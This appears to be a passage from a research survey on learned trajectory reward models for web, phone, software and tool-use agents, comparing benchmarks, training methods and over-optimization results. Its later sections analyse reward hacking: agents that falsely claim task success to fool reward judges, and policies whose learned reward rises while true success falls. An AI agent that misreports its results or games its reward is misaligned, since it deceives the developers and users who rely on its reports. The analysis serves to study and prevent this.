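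The update raises the probability of assessments that score above the average of their group of eight. If all eight gave the same wrong verdict in the right format, they would have the same score and the model would learn nothing from them. This is why the second stage uses trajectories that the model sometimes judges correctly.

The table compares the results with those of the untuned models. "S" is success recall, "F" is failure recall and "B" is balanced accuracy, all in percent.

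| Model | Full set: S | F | B | Hard set: S | F | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 59.9 | 79.4 | 97.7 | 14.1 | 55.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4 | 74.5 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 36.9 | 60.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 64.3 |

On the hard set, training increased the number of failures the 9B model rejects from 28 to 114 out of 198. It also reduced the number of successes the model accepts from 84 to 57 out of 86.

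OS-Shepherd catches more failures on the hard set than the untuned 9B model would by rejecting more trajectories at random. If the untuned model randomly rejected 32% of the trajectories it now accepts, its success recall would fall to 66.3%, matching OS-Shepherd's, but its failure recall would rise only to 41.7%, compared with OS-Shepherd's 57.6%. Training has therefore taught the model something about which trajectories are likely to have failed. Giving the untuned model a stricter prompt would be a harder comparison, since a change of prompt alone made one model in *CUARewardBench* much stricter.

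### New benchmarks, partly familiar environments

Sun and colleagues also compared OS-Shepherd's verdicts with those of the hand-written checkers in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena. On all three benchmarks, both sizes of OS-Shepherd beat every general open model tested, including one about 44 times larger than the 9B model. On WebArena, where most attempts fail, the untuned 9B model was less accurate than a judge that always answers "fail", while OS-Shepherd-9B was about as accurate as the best commercial judges.

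None of the benchmarks' tasks or trajectories appear in the training data, but parts of their environments do. Some web trajectories come from WebArena's websites, though these make up less than 1% of the judges' verdicts. The phone data comes from a collection built around AndroidWorld, and the Ubuntu environment extends OSWorld's. The test therefore shows transfer to new tasks more than to new websites or applications.

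According to Sun and colleagues, training mainly shifted the model's balance between success recall and failure recall on these benchmarks. The model caught more failures but recognized slightly fewer successes, and its balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat.

A change like this can raise accuracy a lot without making a judge better at telling success from failure. For example, a lenient judge with a success recall of 95% and a failure recall of 55% has the same balanced accuracy, 75%, as a strict judge with recalls of 70% and 80%. If 20% of attempts succeed, the lenient judge is right 63% of the time and the strict one 78%. If 70% succeed, the figures are 83% and 73%.

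This could explain much of the improvement on WebArena, but not the results on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where most trajectories succeed. There, a model that gained failure recall and lost an equal amount of success recall would become less accurate. But OS-Shepherd-9B was more accurate than its untuned base on both, so its balanced accuracy must have risen at least a little.

A stricter operating point helps with filtering when successes are rare. If 10% of attempts succeeded and each model kept its recalls from the full OSReward set, precision would be 22% for the untuned 9B model and 41% for OS-Shepherd-9B. Judging every attempt more strictly by the same amount makes no difference to best-of-N, because the ranking stays the same.

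### Is checking a general skill?

One reason to expect learned rewards to transfer is that judging a trajectory involves similar steps across websites, applications and tasks. The reward model has to find the requirements in the instruction, look for evidence in the trajectory that each was met, and reject the attempt if something is missing. A language model can already do some of this before any reward training.

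An ablation in *AgentRM* partly supports this explanation. Xia and colleagues removed the observations and the agent's reasoning from the reward model's input, leaving only the actions. In the three training environments, the average score fell from 60.1 to 58.0, still well above the 52.5 of a greedy attempt. In the six new environments, it fell from 56.7 to 47.2, almost the same as the greedy score of 47.0. The maze again accounts for much of this larger drop, but the pattern remains without it. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on actions, but this seems true only in the environments it was trained on. A sequence of clicks that leads to success in one environment is little evidence of success in another, so a reward model also needs information about what the clicks did.

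The skill doesn't extend to every kind of task. When Xia and colleagues also used AgentRM to choose among five attempts at math problems, the score fell from 81.1 to 79.1 on one set and rose from 48.4 to 49.2 on another. They take this as evidence that AgentRM has learned general reasoning, but a scorer that could recognize correct solutions should have clearly raised both scores.

Transfer might also fail because websites have different conventions. A common error in Web-Shepherd's checklists is a step for filtering results when the website has no filter. An agent that finds the right product anyway would lose reward for missing a step it could not take. Broad subgoals make the reward depend less on a site's exact buttons, but they still rely on assumptions about how the site works.

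Hidden state can also mislead judges, on familiar tasks as well as unfamiliar ones. On OSWorld, eight judges accepted 20% of failures in shorter runs and 37% in runs of more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues also found more false successes in applications where the result is hard to verify. Training on more websites won't help if the judge's input lacks the necessary evidence. Length may also be a problem for OS-Shepherd, since half of its training trajectories have 12 steps or fewer.

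The evidence on unfamiliar agents is mixed. AgentRM's training data contains only attempts by Llama 8B, but using it to pick the best of five attempts raised the overall score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent by 12.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-14B by 7.2. However, the Qwen agent's score on tool queries fell from 80.0 to 48.3, while Llama agents with 3 billion or more parameters improved on the same tasks. AgentRM may have scored Qwen's way of using tools inaccurately, or Qwen's five sampled attempts may have been much worse than its greedy one. The average score of the sampled attempts would show which explanation is right.

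OS-Shepherd should be less sensitive to style because its training data includes agents from five model families. But those five include all four families that produced OSReward's trajectories, so OSReward doesn't test OS-Shepherd on an unfamiliar family.

### Scoring steps without training a reward model

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, are more pessimistic about transfer. They say that reward models trained for one domain often fail to generalize across tasks or environments, and propose a score that doesn't require training one. It compares a policy after reinforcement learning with the version before it:

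A(s, a) = β × log [π(a|s) ÷ π_ref(a|s)]

Here π is the policy after training and π_ref is the earlier version. An action gets a positive score if training made it more likely in situation s. Direct preference optimization uses a similar ratio in place of a reward. When the environment's responses are partly random, as they are for agents, the ratio no longer gives the exact reward. Oh and colleagues prove that it still gives the advantage A, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. They assume that π is the best possible policy under the penalty for departing from π_ref.

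In reported experiments that cover WebShop and several tool-use benchmarks, this score outperforms trained reward models at choosing among attempts and predicting success. Because the score comes from general training, it can't overfit to the websites in a reward model's data, but it can still be wrong on a website where the policy has learned poor behavior.

The method requires token probabilities from both versions of the policy, which rules out most commercial models. The token scores can be added, averaged or otherwise combined into a score for the whole trajectory, and Oh and colleagues choose the best way for each task. Making that choice for a new website would require some attempts labeled with their outcomes.

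### How much of this evidence concerns demonstrations?

Only Web-Shepherd learned from human demonstrations contrasted with failures made for training. Those failures are single actions proposed by a model, not complete trajectories, so its results are weak evidence of whether a reward model can judge a finished run on a new website. AgentRM and OS-Shepherd both trained on real attempts by agents, with labels from checkers for AgentRM and from agreeing judges for OS-Shepherd. ARMAP trained on complete synthesized failures, but its main tests use the environments that supplied its training data.

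None of these studies trains a reward model on demonstrations and complete synthesized failures, then tests it on websites kept out of training. The results for OS-Shepherd and AgentRM don't show whether such a model would transfer, because their failures contain mistakes that agents actually make. A model trained on altered demonstrations may instead learn to spot the alterations. It could then score well on altered demonstrations from a new website but still accept most real failures there, so a test of transfer has to include real failed attempts.

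## What do software and tool-use agents show when learned rewards are compared with tests?

Researchers can measure how many failed attempts a reward model accepts more easily in software than on most websites, because many programming tasks come with tests. The agent receives a description of a bug, explores the code, edits it and submits a patch, which is the list of its changes. Tests that the agent never sees then determine whether the patch fixes the bug, and researchers can compare the reward model's scores with the results. Tool use allows a similar comparison when a data set lists the correct call for each request.

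Tests also supply the training labels for the software reward models below, which learn from agents' attempts marked as successes or failures rather than from demonstrations alone. Developers without tests to label attempts would probably get weaker results.

### Choosing among patches

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, each with working tests. They trained a reward model on 1,318 successful attempts and an equal number of failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 443 of the successes. The other 875 came from the 32-billion-parameter agent that the reward model would later judge. The reward model reads the trajectory and answers yes or no, and its score is

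R = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 20.6% with one attempt and 32.0% when the reward model picked one of 16 attempts. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct for 42.8% of the issues, so the reward model achieved about half of the possible gain.

With eight attempts per issue, a reward model trained on attempts by both the weaker agent and the stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude, reached about 27%, while one trained only on the stronger models' attempts stopped improving at about 22%. A reward model trained only on a stronger model's runs may judge a weaker agent poorly because the weaker agent makes different mistakes. But the stronger models also supplied fewer runs, which may explain part of the difference.

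In a second experiment, with an agent that follows a fixed workflow, Pan and colleagues kept at most two successes per task so that easy tasks would not dominate the data. With eight attempts, a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised the result on an easier set of issues from 19.7% to 26.3%. Results with a 7-billion-parameter reward model stopped improving after four attempts.

### A learned score against generated tests

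The hidden tests can't be used to choose a patch, but a model can write new ones. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a second agent to write tests that reproduce the bug, and combined these with the project's existing tests. They compared this method with a 14-billion-parameter reward model that learned from correct and incorrect trajectories and didn't run any code.

| Method of choosing among 26 attempts | Issues solved |
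|---|---|
| None (a single attempt) | 34.4% |
| Reward model | 42.8% |
| Generated and existing tests | 43.7% |
| Reward model and tests together | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combined method keeps the patches with the highest reward scores, ranks them by the number of tests they pass, and breaks the many ties by reward score. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests accepted an incorrect patch and rejected a correct one.

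The large gain from the combination suggests that the reward model and the tests make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues gained much less from a vote among prompted judges, which tend to fail on the same trajectories. Developers who can run any tests should therefore add them to a learned score. Adding only the project's existing tests raised the reward model's result from 42.9% to 47.4%.

Jain and colleagues also trained reward models on parts of the record to find out what the models rely on. The label of the middle row is ambiguous in the original, but the description of the experiment implies that the model in that row was trained without the agent's written thoughts.

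| Input | Accuracy | Issues solved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, which can mislead it. In one failed run that the model accepted, the highest attention weights were on the agent's list of its achievements and the sentence "Great! The fix works." This is only one example, and attention weights are weak evidence of what caused a verdict.

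The table supports a milder conclusion, that most of what the trajectory adds seems to come from the actions and observations. Removing everything except the patch lowers the score by 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for removing only the thoughts. The actions and observations include the code around the patch and the output of any tests the agent ran. This is legitimate evidence, since a patch alone shows only the lines that changed.

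### Equal at choosing, unequal as rewards

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a larger reward model on about 100,000 trajectories from Qwen and Claude models, again using tests to label them. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0% and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%.

The reward model from Pan and colleagues, which learned from weaker agents, reached only 51.2% and 65.4% on the same two agents, slightly below their scores with a single attempt. One likely reason is that only 12.5% of the trajectories fit within its limit of 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues gave their own reward model the same limit, best-of-32 reached 67.4%, compared with 74.4% at 256,000 tokens.

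The most important experiment compared two early reward models, A and B, that were almost equally good at choosing among attempts, improving the result by 4.7 and 4.5 points respectively. When they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the policy trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

Best-of-N uses only the highest score in each group of attempts, but reinforcement learning uses all of them. In Shum and colleagues' training, the update for attempt i depends on its advantage:

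advantage_i = (reward_i − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The table applies this to four attempts at one issue, with invented scores.

| Attempt | A's score | Advantage | B's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +0.93 |
| 2, correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.67 |
| 3, wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| 4, wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.7 | +0.19 |

Both reward models give the highest score to the first attempt, which is correct. But training with B would make the other correct attempt less probable and both wrong attempts more probable.

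Shum and colleagues propose two further measures to catch this. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores above a randomly chosen failed one. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's. The second is calibration. A reward model is calibrated if its scores match success rates, so that, for example, 70% of runs that score 0.7 succeed. To measure calibration error, they sort the runs into ten bins by score and average the gap between the mean score and the success rate in each bin. By this measure, A was three times better calibrated than B.

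A reward model can be poorly calibrated and still choose well among attempts. The density-ratio result implies that the share of successes in the training data shifts every score. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, but the reward model was trained on four failures for every success. A run with a true success probability of 80% then scores only 0.5, although the ranking of runs stays the same. In Shum and colleagues' tests, changing the training mix from two successes per failure to eight failures per success raised the calibration error on Flash's runs from 0.080 to 0.349, but the best-of-32 result fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%.

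For the same reason, a uniform shift can't explain why B failed as a reward, because it doesn't move wrong attempts above correct ones. A calibrated reward doesn't always produce the same average update as the true outcomes, although Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that it does. Suppose the agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A reward model that scores every attempt with its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1, is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90. But all attempts at the same task get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them.

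The experiment therefore shows that gains in best-of-N don't predict how well a reward model works in training, but it doesn't show that calibration is the cause. A and B also differed in AUC, in the ratio of successes to failures, and in the agents and data sets their training data came from. AUC measured within each task would be a more direct test, since reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task.

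Calibration matters more when a developer adds the score to a fixed reward. Shum and colleagues' best results came from such a combination:

- 1 + score if the patch passes the tests
- score if it fails them
- −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish

Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed patch can never receive a higher reward than a passing one. The learned score ranks only attempts with the same test result. This is most useful when every attempt fails, because the policy could learn nothing from the tests alone.

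The combined reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 issues. The table gives results, in percent, for four other benchmarks. The last row uses a third reward model, which was also good at selecting among attempts but had a low AUC and poor calibration.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
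|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Combining the two rewards produced small but consistent gains. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on these benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress early in training but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in its scores. A poor reward model hurt performance far more than a good one improved it.

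### Tool calls with a reference answer

A tool call names a function and gives values for its parameters. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, trained reward models on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect calls. The correct calls came from public data sets. For the incorrect calls, the researchers had 11 open models answer the same requests and kept the answers that differed from the correct ones. They replaced function and parameter names with random strings so that the models couldn't repeat memorized answers.

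This is closer to learning from demonstrations than the software studies are, because the reference call serves as the demonstration and the failures are real mistakes. But a call that differs from the reference counts as a failure even if it would also work.

ToolRM uses the pairwise loss with an extra term:

loss = −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻) + 0.01 × (R⁺ + R⁻)²

Here R⁺ and R⁻ are the scores of the correct and incorrect calls. (The paper prints the extra term with the opposite sign, which would defeat its purpose.) The term pulls the midpoint of each pair toward zero, which determines the constant that the pairwise loss leaves unspecified. The speakers that scored 1.2 and 0.4 and the sneakers that scored −3.0 and −3.8 would both move toward 0.4 and −0.4, so one threshold could serve for both.

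Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, FC-RewardBench, with 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call. One incorrect call, for example, sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6. ToolRM's 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions beat every other model tested, including prompted judges with up to 685 billion parameters. But the test suits ToolRM unusually well, because about 73% of the benchmark's incorrect calls came from models that also produced ToolRM's training failures, including 46% from the smallest of those models.

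The best-of-32 results are stronger evidence. Using ToolRM-14B to select from 32 answers by Qwen3-0.6B raised the average share of exactly correct answers across five other benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the much larger Qwen3-32B's score with a single attempt. The gain was only 2.1 points for xLAM-2-32B, a strong model that specializes in tool calls.

Results are mixed on longer conversations, which are closer to the trajectories of a web agent. The table shows multi-turn accuracy on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks the state of the environment and the agent's responses.

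| Agent | One greedy attempt | Best-of-32 with ToolRM-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 65.3% | 63.3% |

All four xLAM-2 models got worse, possibly because their sampled attempts were weaker than their greedy ones. If so, ToolRM did not make up for the difference.

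ToolRM is also biased toward calling tools. With Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced errors on single-turn tasks from 742 to 573, but the number of times the agent called a tool when none was suitable rose from 185 to 210. Only about 6% of the training pairs cover requests for which no tool is suitable.

In a test of data filtering, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.5% after training on the 8,000 examples that ToolRM scored highest, compared with 61.0% after training on all 16,000 and 58.4% after training on a random half. Agarwal and colleagues did not use ToolRM as a reward for reinforcement learning. Given SWE-RM's results, ToolRM's success in best-of-N and filtering does not guarantee that it would work as one.

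### A reward for resembling the annotated plan

*Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* used its reward model for reinforcement learning. The data consists of 1,275 synthetic conversations about office tasks, each annotated with the correct sequence of skills, such as searching, editing a document and sending a message. That sequence serves as the successful example, and three copies with skills swapped, deleted, replaced or inserted serve as failed ones.

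The loss requires a larger gap for copies that differ more:

loss = −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻ − m)

The margin m is calculated from the similarity between the correct plan and an altered copy. A matching beginning counts for 45% of the similarity, skills in the same order for 30%, the same skills in any order for 20%, and length for 5%. Suppose the correct plan is to search, edit and send, and the copy swaps the last two skills. If each part is measured as a fraction of the correct plan, the similarity is 0.45 × 1/3 + 0.30 × 2/3 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.60, and the margin is 0.40. Nobody checks whether the altered plan would also accomplish the task, as it might if neither swapped skill depended on the other.

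The reward measures similarity to the annotated plan rather than task success. The trained policy, built on Qwen3-8B, did poorly even at matching the plan, as measured by the share of skills it predicted correctly.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| WebArena | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| BrowseComp+ | 43.5% | 43.3% |

Always predicting the most common skill would score 34.9% on the source data, and the trained policy never predicted a complete sequence correctly. The reward and the source-data metric both measure similarity to the annotated plan, and that similarity barely improved, so these results don't look like over-optimization, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Either the reward model couldn't recognize the right plan for a new task, or reinforcement learning failed to use its scores. The reward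 model's accuracy on held-out pairs would help show which explanation is right.

### What the tests leave out

A patch can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code, or change an interface that the user expected to stay the same. None of these studies measures whether a learned score can detect such problems. A reward model trained on test results may miss them, because it learns to predict whether a patch will pass. This training doesn't teach it to score a clean patch above a messy one that also passes, unless clean patches passed more often in the training data.

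A learned score can correct some faults in the tests. Shum and colleagues point out that tests from real projects are often too specific, and sometimes unrelated to the issue. If such errors are random, a reward model trained on thousands of tasks can average them out, but averaging can't make up for tests that all miss the same quality.

A program can check some of these qualities. For example, Lauffer and colleagues filter out repetitive runs just by counting identical actions and file reads in a row. Maintainability is harder to define, which makes demonstrations more attractive. Changes that a project's maintainers accepted are examples of code they were willing to maintain. A developer could contrast them with agents' patches that pass the same tests, so that a reward model couldn't separate the two groups by predicting test results.

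That contrast has the same weakness as adversarial imitation, because the reward model could learn to distinguish human code from an agent's. It would be better to compare agents' patches that reviewers accepted with ones that passed the tests but that reviewers rejected, although this again requires human labels.

Unstated requests are even harder. A reward model could learn a general convention, such as not renaming public functions without being asked, from many reviewed patches, but it can't learn one user's preference if nothing in the record reveals it.

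Software is also a favorable case for learned rewards, because the outcome is text and tests make labels easy to get. SWE-RM had about 100,000 trajectories to learn from, yet its AUC on the two Qwen agents was only 0.78 and 0.77, which means it scored a random failure above a random success more than a fifth of the time. Labels for maintainability would be scarcer and more subjective, so a score trained on them is safer for choosing among patches that already pass the tests than as the only reward in training.

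## What happens when an agent is trained to maximize a learned trajectory reward?

A reward model used to choose among finished attempts can only select mistakes already present in those attempts. In reinforcement learning, the score changes the policy, so behavior that the reward model wrongly rewards can become more common. Shum and colleagues saw training collapse with one reward model and succeed with another that was about equally good at choosing among patches. A short derivation shows that the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors.

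### Two ways to earn more reward

Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, a1 the share of successes that the reward model accepts, and a0 the share of failures that it accepts. In other words, a1 is success recall and a0 is 1 minus failure recall. If an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is

J = a1 × p + a0 × (1 − p) = a0 + (a1 − a0) × p

Training moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. By the product rule,

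∇J = (a1 − a0) ∇p + p ∇a1 + (1 − p) ∇a0

If the two error rates stay fixed at a1 = 0.9 and a0 = 0.2, the last two terms are zero and the gradient is 0.7 times what a perfect checker would give. It points in the same direction, so the policy still learns to do the task, but more slowly and from noisier data. This holds for any fixed error rates with a1 greater than a0.

But the error rates can change even if the reward model stays fixed, because they are averages over the policy's own attempts, and the policy can start to succeed or fail in different ways. Sometimes this is useful. For example, an agent that learns to finish on the order confirmation page makes its successes easier to recognize, which raises a1.

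The last term causes the trouble. Suppose an agent buys the right sneakers in 40% of its attempts. After 20% of its failures, it confidently states that it bought the right pair. The reward model accepts 60% of the failures that end with such a claim and 10% of the others, so its overall acceptance rate for failures, a0, is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. It accepts 90% of the successes. The table shows the reward that would result from different changes in the agent's behavior.

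| Policy | True success | Failures with a false claim | a0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Shops better | 50% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Claims success after every failure | 40% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Does the same and also gives up sooner | 30% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Never succeeds and always claims success | 0% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.60 |

An agent that never made a false claim would need a true success rate of about 78% to earn as much reward as the agent in the third row. Making the false claim is probably easier to learn, because it only requires adding one sentence at the end, while shopping better requires better queries and more careful reading. False claims also weaken the incentive to improve. Once every failure ends with a false claim, a1 − a0 falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so each additional real success adds less than half as much reward as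 before.

These acceptance rates are invented to illustrate a real weakness. Sun and colleagues found that many of the failed trajectories accepted by prompted judges end with the agent falsely claiming to have completed the task.

*WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, uses a reward of 0 or 1 and an update equivalent to imitating only the successful trajectories. If the reward comes from a model that accepts a false claim, the policy imitates that trajectory as though it were a demonstration.

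### How far can selection move the policy?

Best-of-N puts a limit on this kind of damage. Let u be the share of the policy's attempts that score lower than a given attempt. For a single random attempt, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N attempts, its probability density is N × u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of that density:

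log N + (N − 1) × average of log u = log N − (N − 1) ÷ N

because log u averages −1/N for the best of N. Ties make the divergence smaller. For N = 10, the limit is 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. For N = 1,000, it is still only 5.9.

Best-of-N selection can make an attempt at most N times as probable as it was before selection. If a certain kind of false success occurs in 1 of 1,000 attempts, best-of-10 returns one at most 1% of the time, even if the reward model always ranks it first.

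Reinforcement learning has no such limit because its updates accumulate. If each update raised the odds of that false success by 5%, it would make up about 95% of attempts after 200 updates. Best-of-N would need about 2,300 attempts per task to return the false success 90% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy restrains both this growth and real improvements.

Selecting at every step is between the two. In Choudhury's AgentPRM, best-of-N picks one of 16 candidate actions at each turn. This allows a divergence of up to 1.8 nats per turn, which can add up to as much as 55 nats over 30 turns.

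The classic measurements of what this pressure does come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They worked with single text answers and used a large reward model in place of the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers then maximized the smaller models' scores. The larger model's score rose at first, then peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves described its change:

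- best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 2 and β were 0.5, the peak would be at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches with about 150 attempts. Reinforcement learning used more divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, so a given number of nats doesn't carry the same risk under both methods. There is also no reason to expect constants fitted to text answers in 2022 to apply to a web agent today.

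### AgentPRM's reward rose while success fell

Choudhury measured over-optimization directly in an agent, on the household tasks of the text game ALFWorld. AgentPRM trains the reward model's prediction Q(s, a) toward a target Q̂, the average result of the recorded attempts that took that action in that situation, by minimizing

loss = −Q̂ × log Q(s, a) − (1 − Q̂) × log(1 − Q(s, a))

Suppose four attempts opened the same cabinet at the same point and three of them succeeded. If later rewards are not discounted, the target is 0.75. The policy then trains against the reward model as it does in InversePRM.

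Choudhury trained the reward model on 10,000 attempts and kept training the policy to maximize its reward. After 400 steps, the true success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward on validation data kept rising. On the paper's main test set of 134 tasks, a 12-point drop would mean 16 fewer completed tasks.

Choudhury attributes the problem to a reward model trained on too little data. The training set has 3,257 games, so 10,000 attempts are only about three per game. A situation in AgentPRM includes the complete history, and two attempts at the same game soon diverge. Many targets are therefore probably based on one attempt and are either 0 or 1, even where a second attempt would have ended differently. 70,000 attempts would provide about 21 per game. In the main training runs, success levelled off at the end of each round but didn't collapse, and training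 a new reward model on the new policy's attempts allowed further gains.

A falling success rate alone doesn't prove over-optimization. In another of Choudhury's runs with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% and then recovered, which he attributes to noise in the reward model. A learned reward that keeps rising while success falls is stronger evidence, but detecting this requires a measure of true success, which developers lack on tasks without a checker.

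Choudhury also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require measuring true success. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but the policy's score rose under all of them, presumably because they had learned similar mistakes. Prompted judges also tend to fail on the same trajectories as each other.

AgentPRM's labels came from environment outcomes, so this experiment bears on rewards learned from demonstrations only by analogy. Although the labels were about as accurate as possible, the policy still found behavior that the reward model overrated. A reward model trained on demonstrations and synthesized failures also has to generalize from limited data, and some of its labels may be wrong. This is a reason to expect the problem to be at least as bad, but the experiment doesn't test that.

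### Where learned rewards helped

Other agents have improved a lot under imperfect rewards. *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to operate Android phones, with tasks such as searching an online shop for a product and selecting the first result. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with a few human-labeled attempts, judged each new attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Although no reward model was trained for the purpose, the policy could still learn to exploit the judge's errors.

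DigiRL trains the policy to imitate its own better actions, which are identified using two learned estimates. The first estimates how likely the agent is to succeed at an instruction, and DigiRL gives preference to successes on instructions where that likelihood is low. The second estimates the likelihood of success from each screen, and DigiRL keeps actions that raise it by enough. The online version started with about 500 recorded attempts and added about 1,000 new ones.

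| Test tasks | Imitation of human demonstrations | Filtered imitation of the agent's own successes | DigiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 14.6% | 61.5% | 71.9% |
| Web shopping | 17.7% | 57.8% | 67.2% |

The same judge supplied the reward and measured these success rates, so the rates would be high even if the policy had only learned to get high scores from the judge. People therefore checked each policy's results, and for nearly all policies the success rate they found was within 3 percentage points of the judge's. For methods with repeated runs, they checked the run that the judge scored highest, which is a stricter test because the top score is more likely to be an overestimate. The gain of roughly 50 points is therefore almost certainly real.

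DigiRL puts the judge's average error at 2.8%, but agreement on success rates says less about how many failures the judge accepted. The judge's success rate differs from the true one by

a0 × (1 − p) − (1 − a1) × p

so false successes and rejected successes can cancel out. For a weak policy with a true success rate of 15%, there is little room for this. If the judge accepted 90% of successes, a gap of at most 3 points means that it accepted no more than about 5% of failures. For a policy with a success rate of 70%, the same gap would allow it to accept as many as a third. The human check rules out a large inflation of DigiRL's success rate, but it can't rule out that the judge accepted many of the failures that remained.

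DigiRL's preference for successes on hard instructions is also risky, because a judge's precision falls when successes are rare. DigiRL's judge was apparently strict enough for these fairly simple tasks, and training was short. A more lenient judge or a longer run could produce a different result.

In *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance used the agent's own underlying model as the outcome reward model for open-ended tasks on 690 websites. ByteDance prepared the model for this role with targeted annotation and a separate round of reinforcement learning on single verdicts. Its input is the complete text history and the last five screenshots.

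On 300 trajectories that people had labeled, this reward model reached an F1 score of 83.8%. The developers describe its rate of false successes as relatively high but don't report it, and it can't be calculated from the F1 score alone. If half of the 300 attempts were successes, a model could reach that score by accepting 84% of the successes and 16% of the failures, or by accepting 95% of the successes and 32% of the failures.

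The policy also improved on two benchmarks scored by hand-written checkers instead of the reward model. After reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on the desktop tasks of OSWorld (about 17 more of 369 tasks) and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld (10 more of 116). But these gains don't isolate the effect of the learned reward, because the developers averaged the parameters of several versions of the agent, some trained with other rewards. For the version trained on games, programs checked the results, and for the one trained on research questions, GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers.

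The developers checked the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign that the policy was exploiting them. They suggest that false successes did little harm because a failed attempt still contains many correct steps that deserve reward. This is plausible for the steps, but a false claim at the end of the attempt is rewarded too. A simpler explanation from the derivation is that a high rate of false successes merely slows learning if the policy has no easy way to raise that rate. A score on 300 fixed trajectories can't show whether the rate changed during training.

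The evidence from a third system is less direct. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a trained outcome reward model with a curriculum that develops as the agent learns. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) reports a 38.4% success rate for WebRL on WebArena-Lite. It also reuses WebRL's reward model to check final goals during training, while Gemini 2.5 Pro checks intermediate milestones. With this training, the success rate of its 12-billion-parameter agent went from 6.4% to 43.0%.

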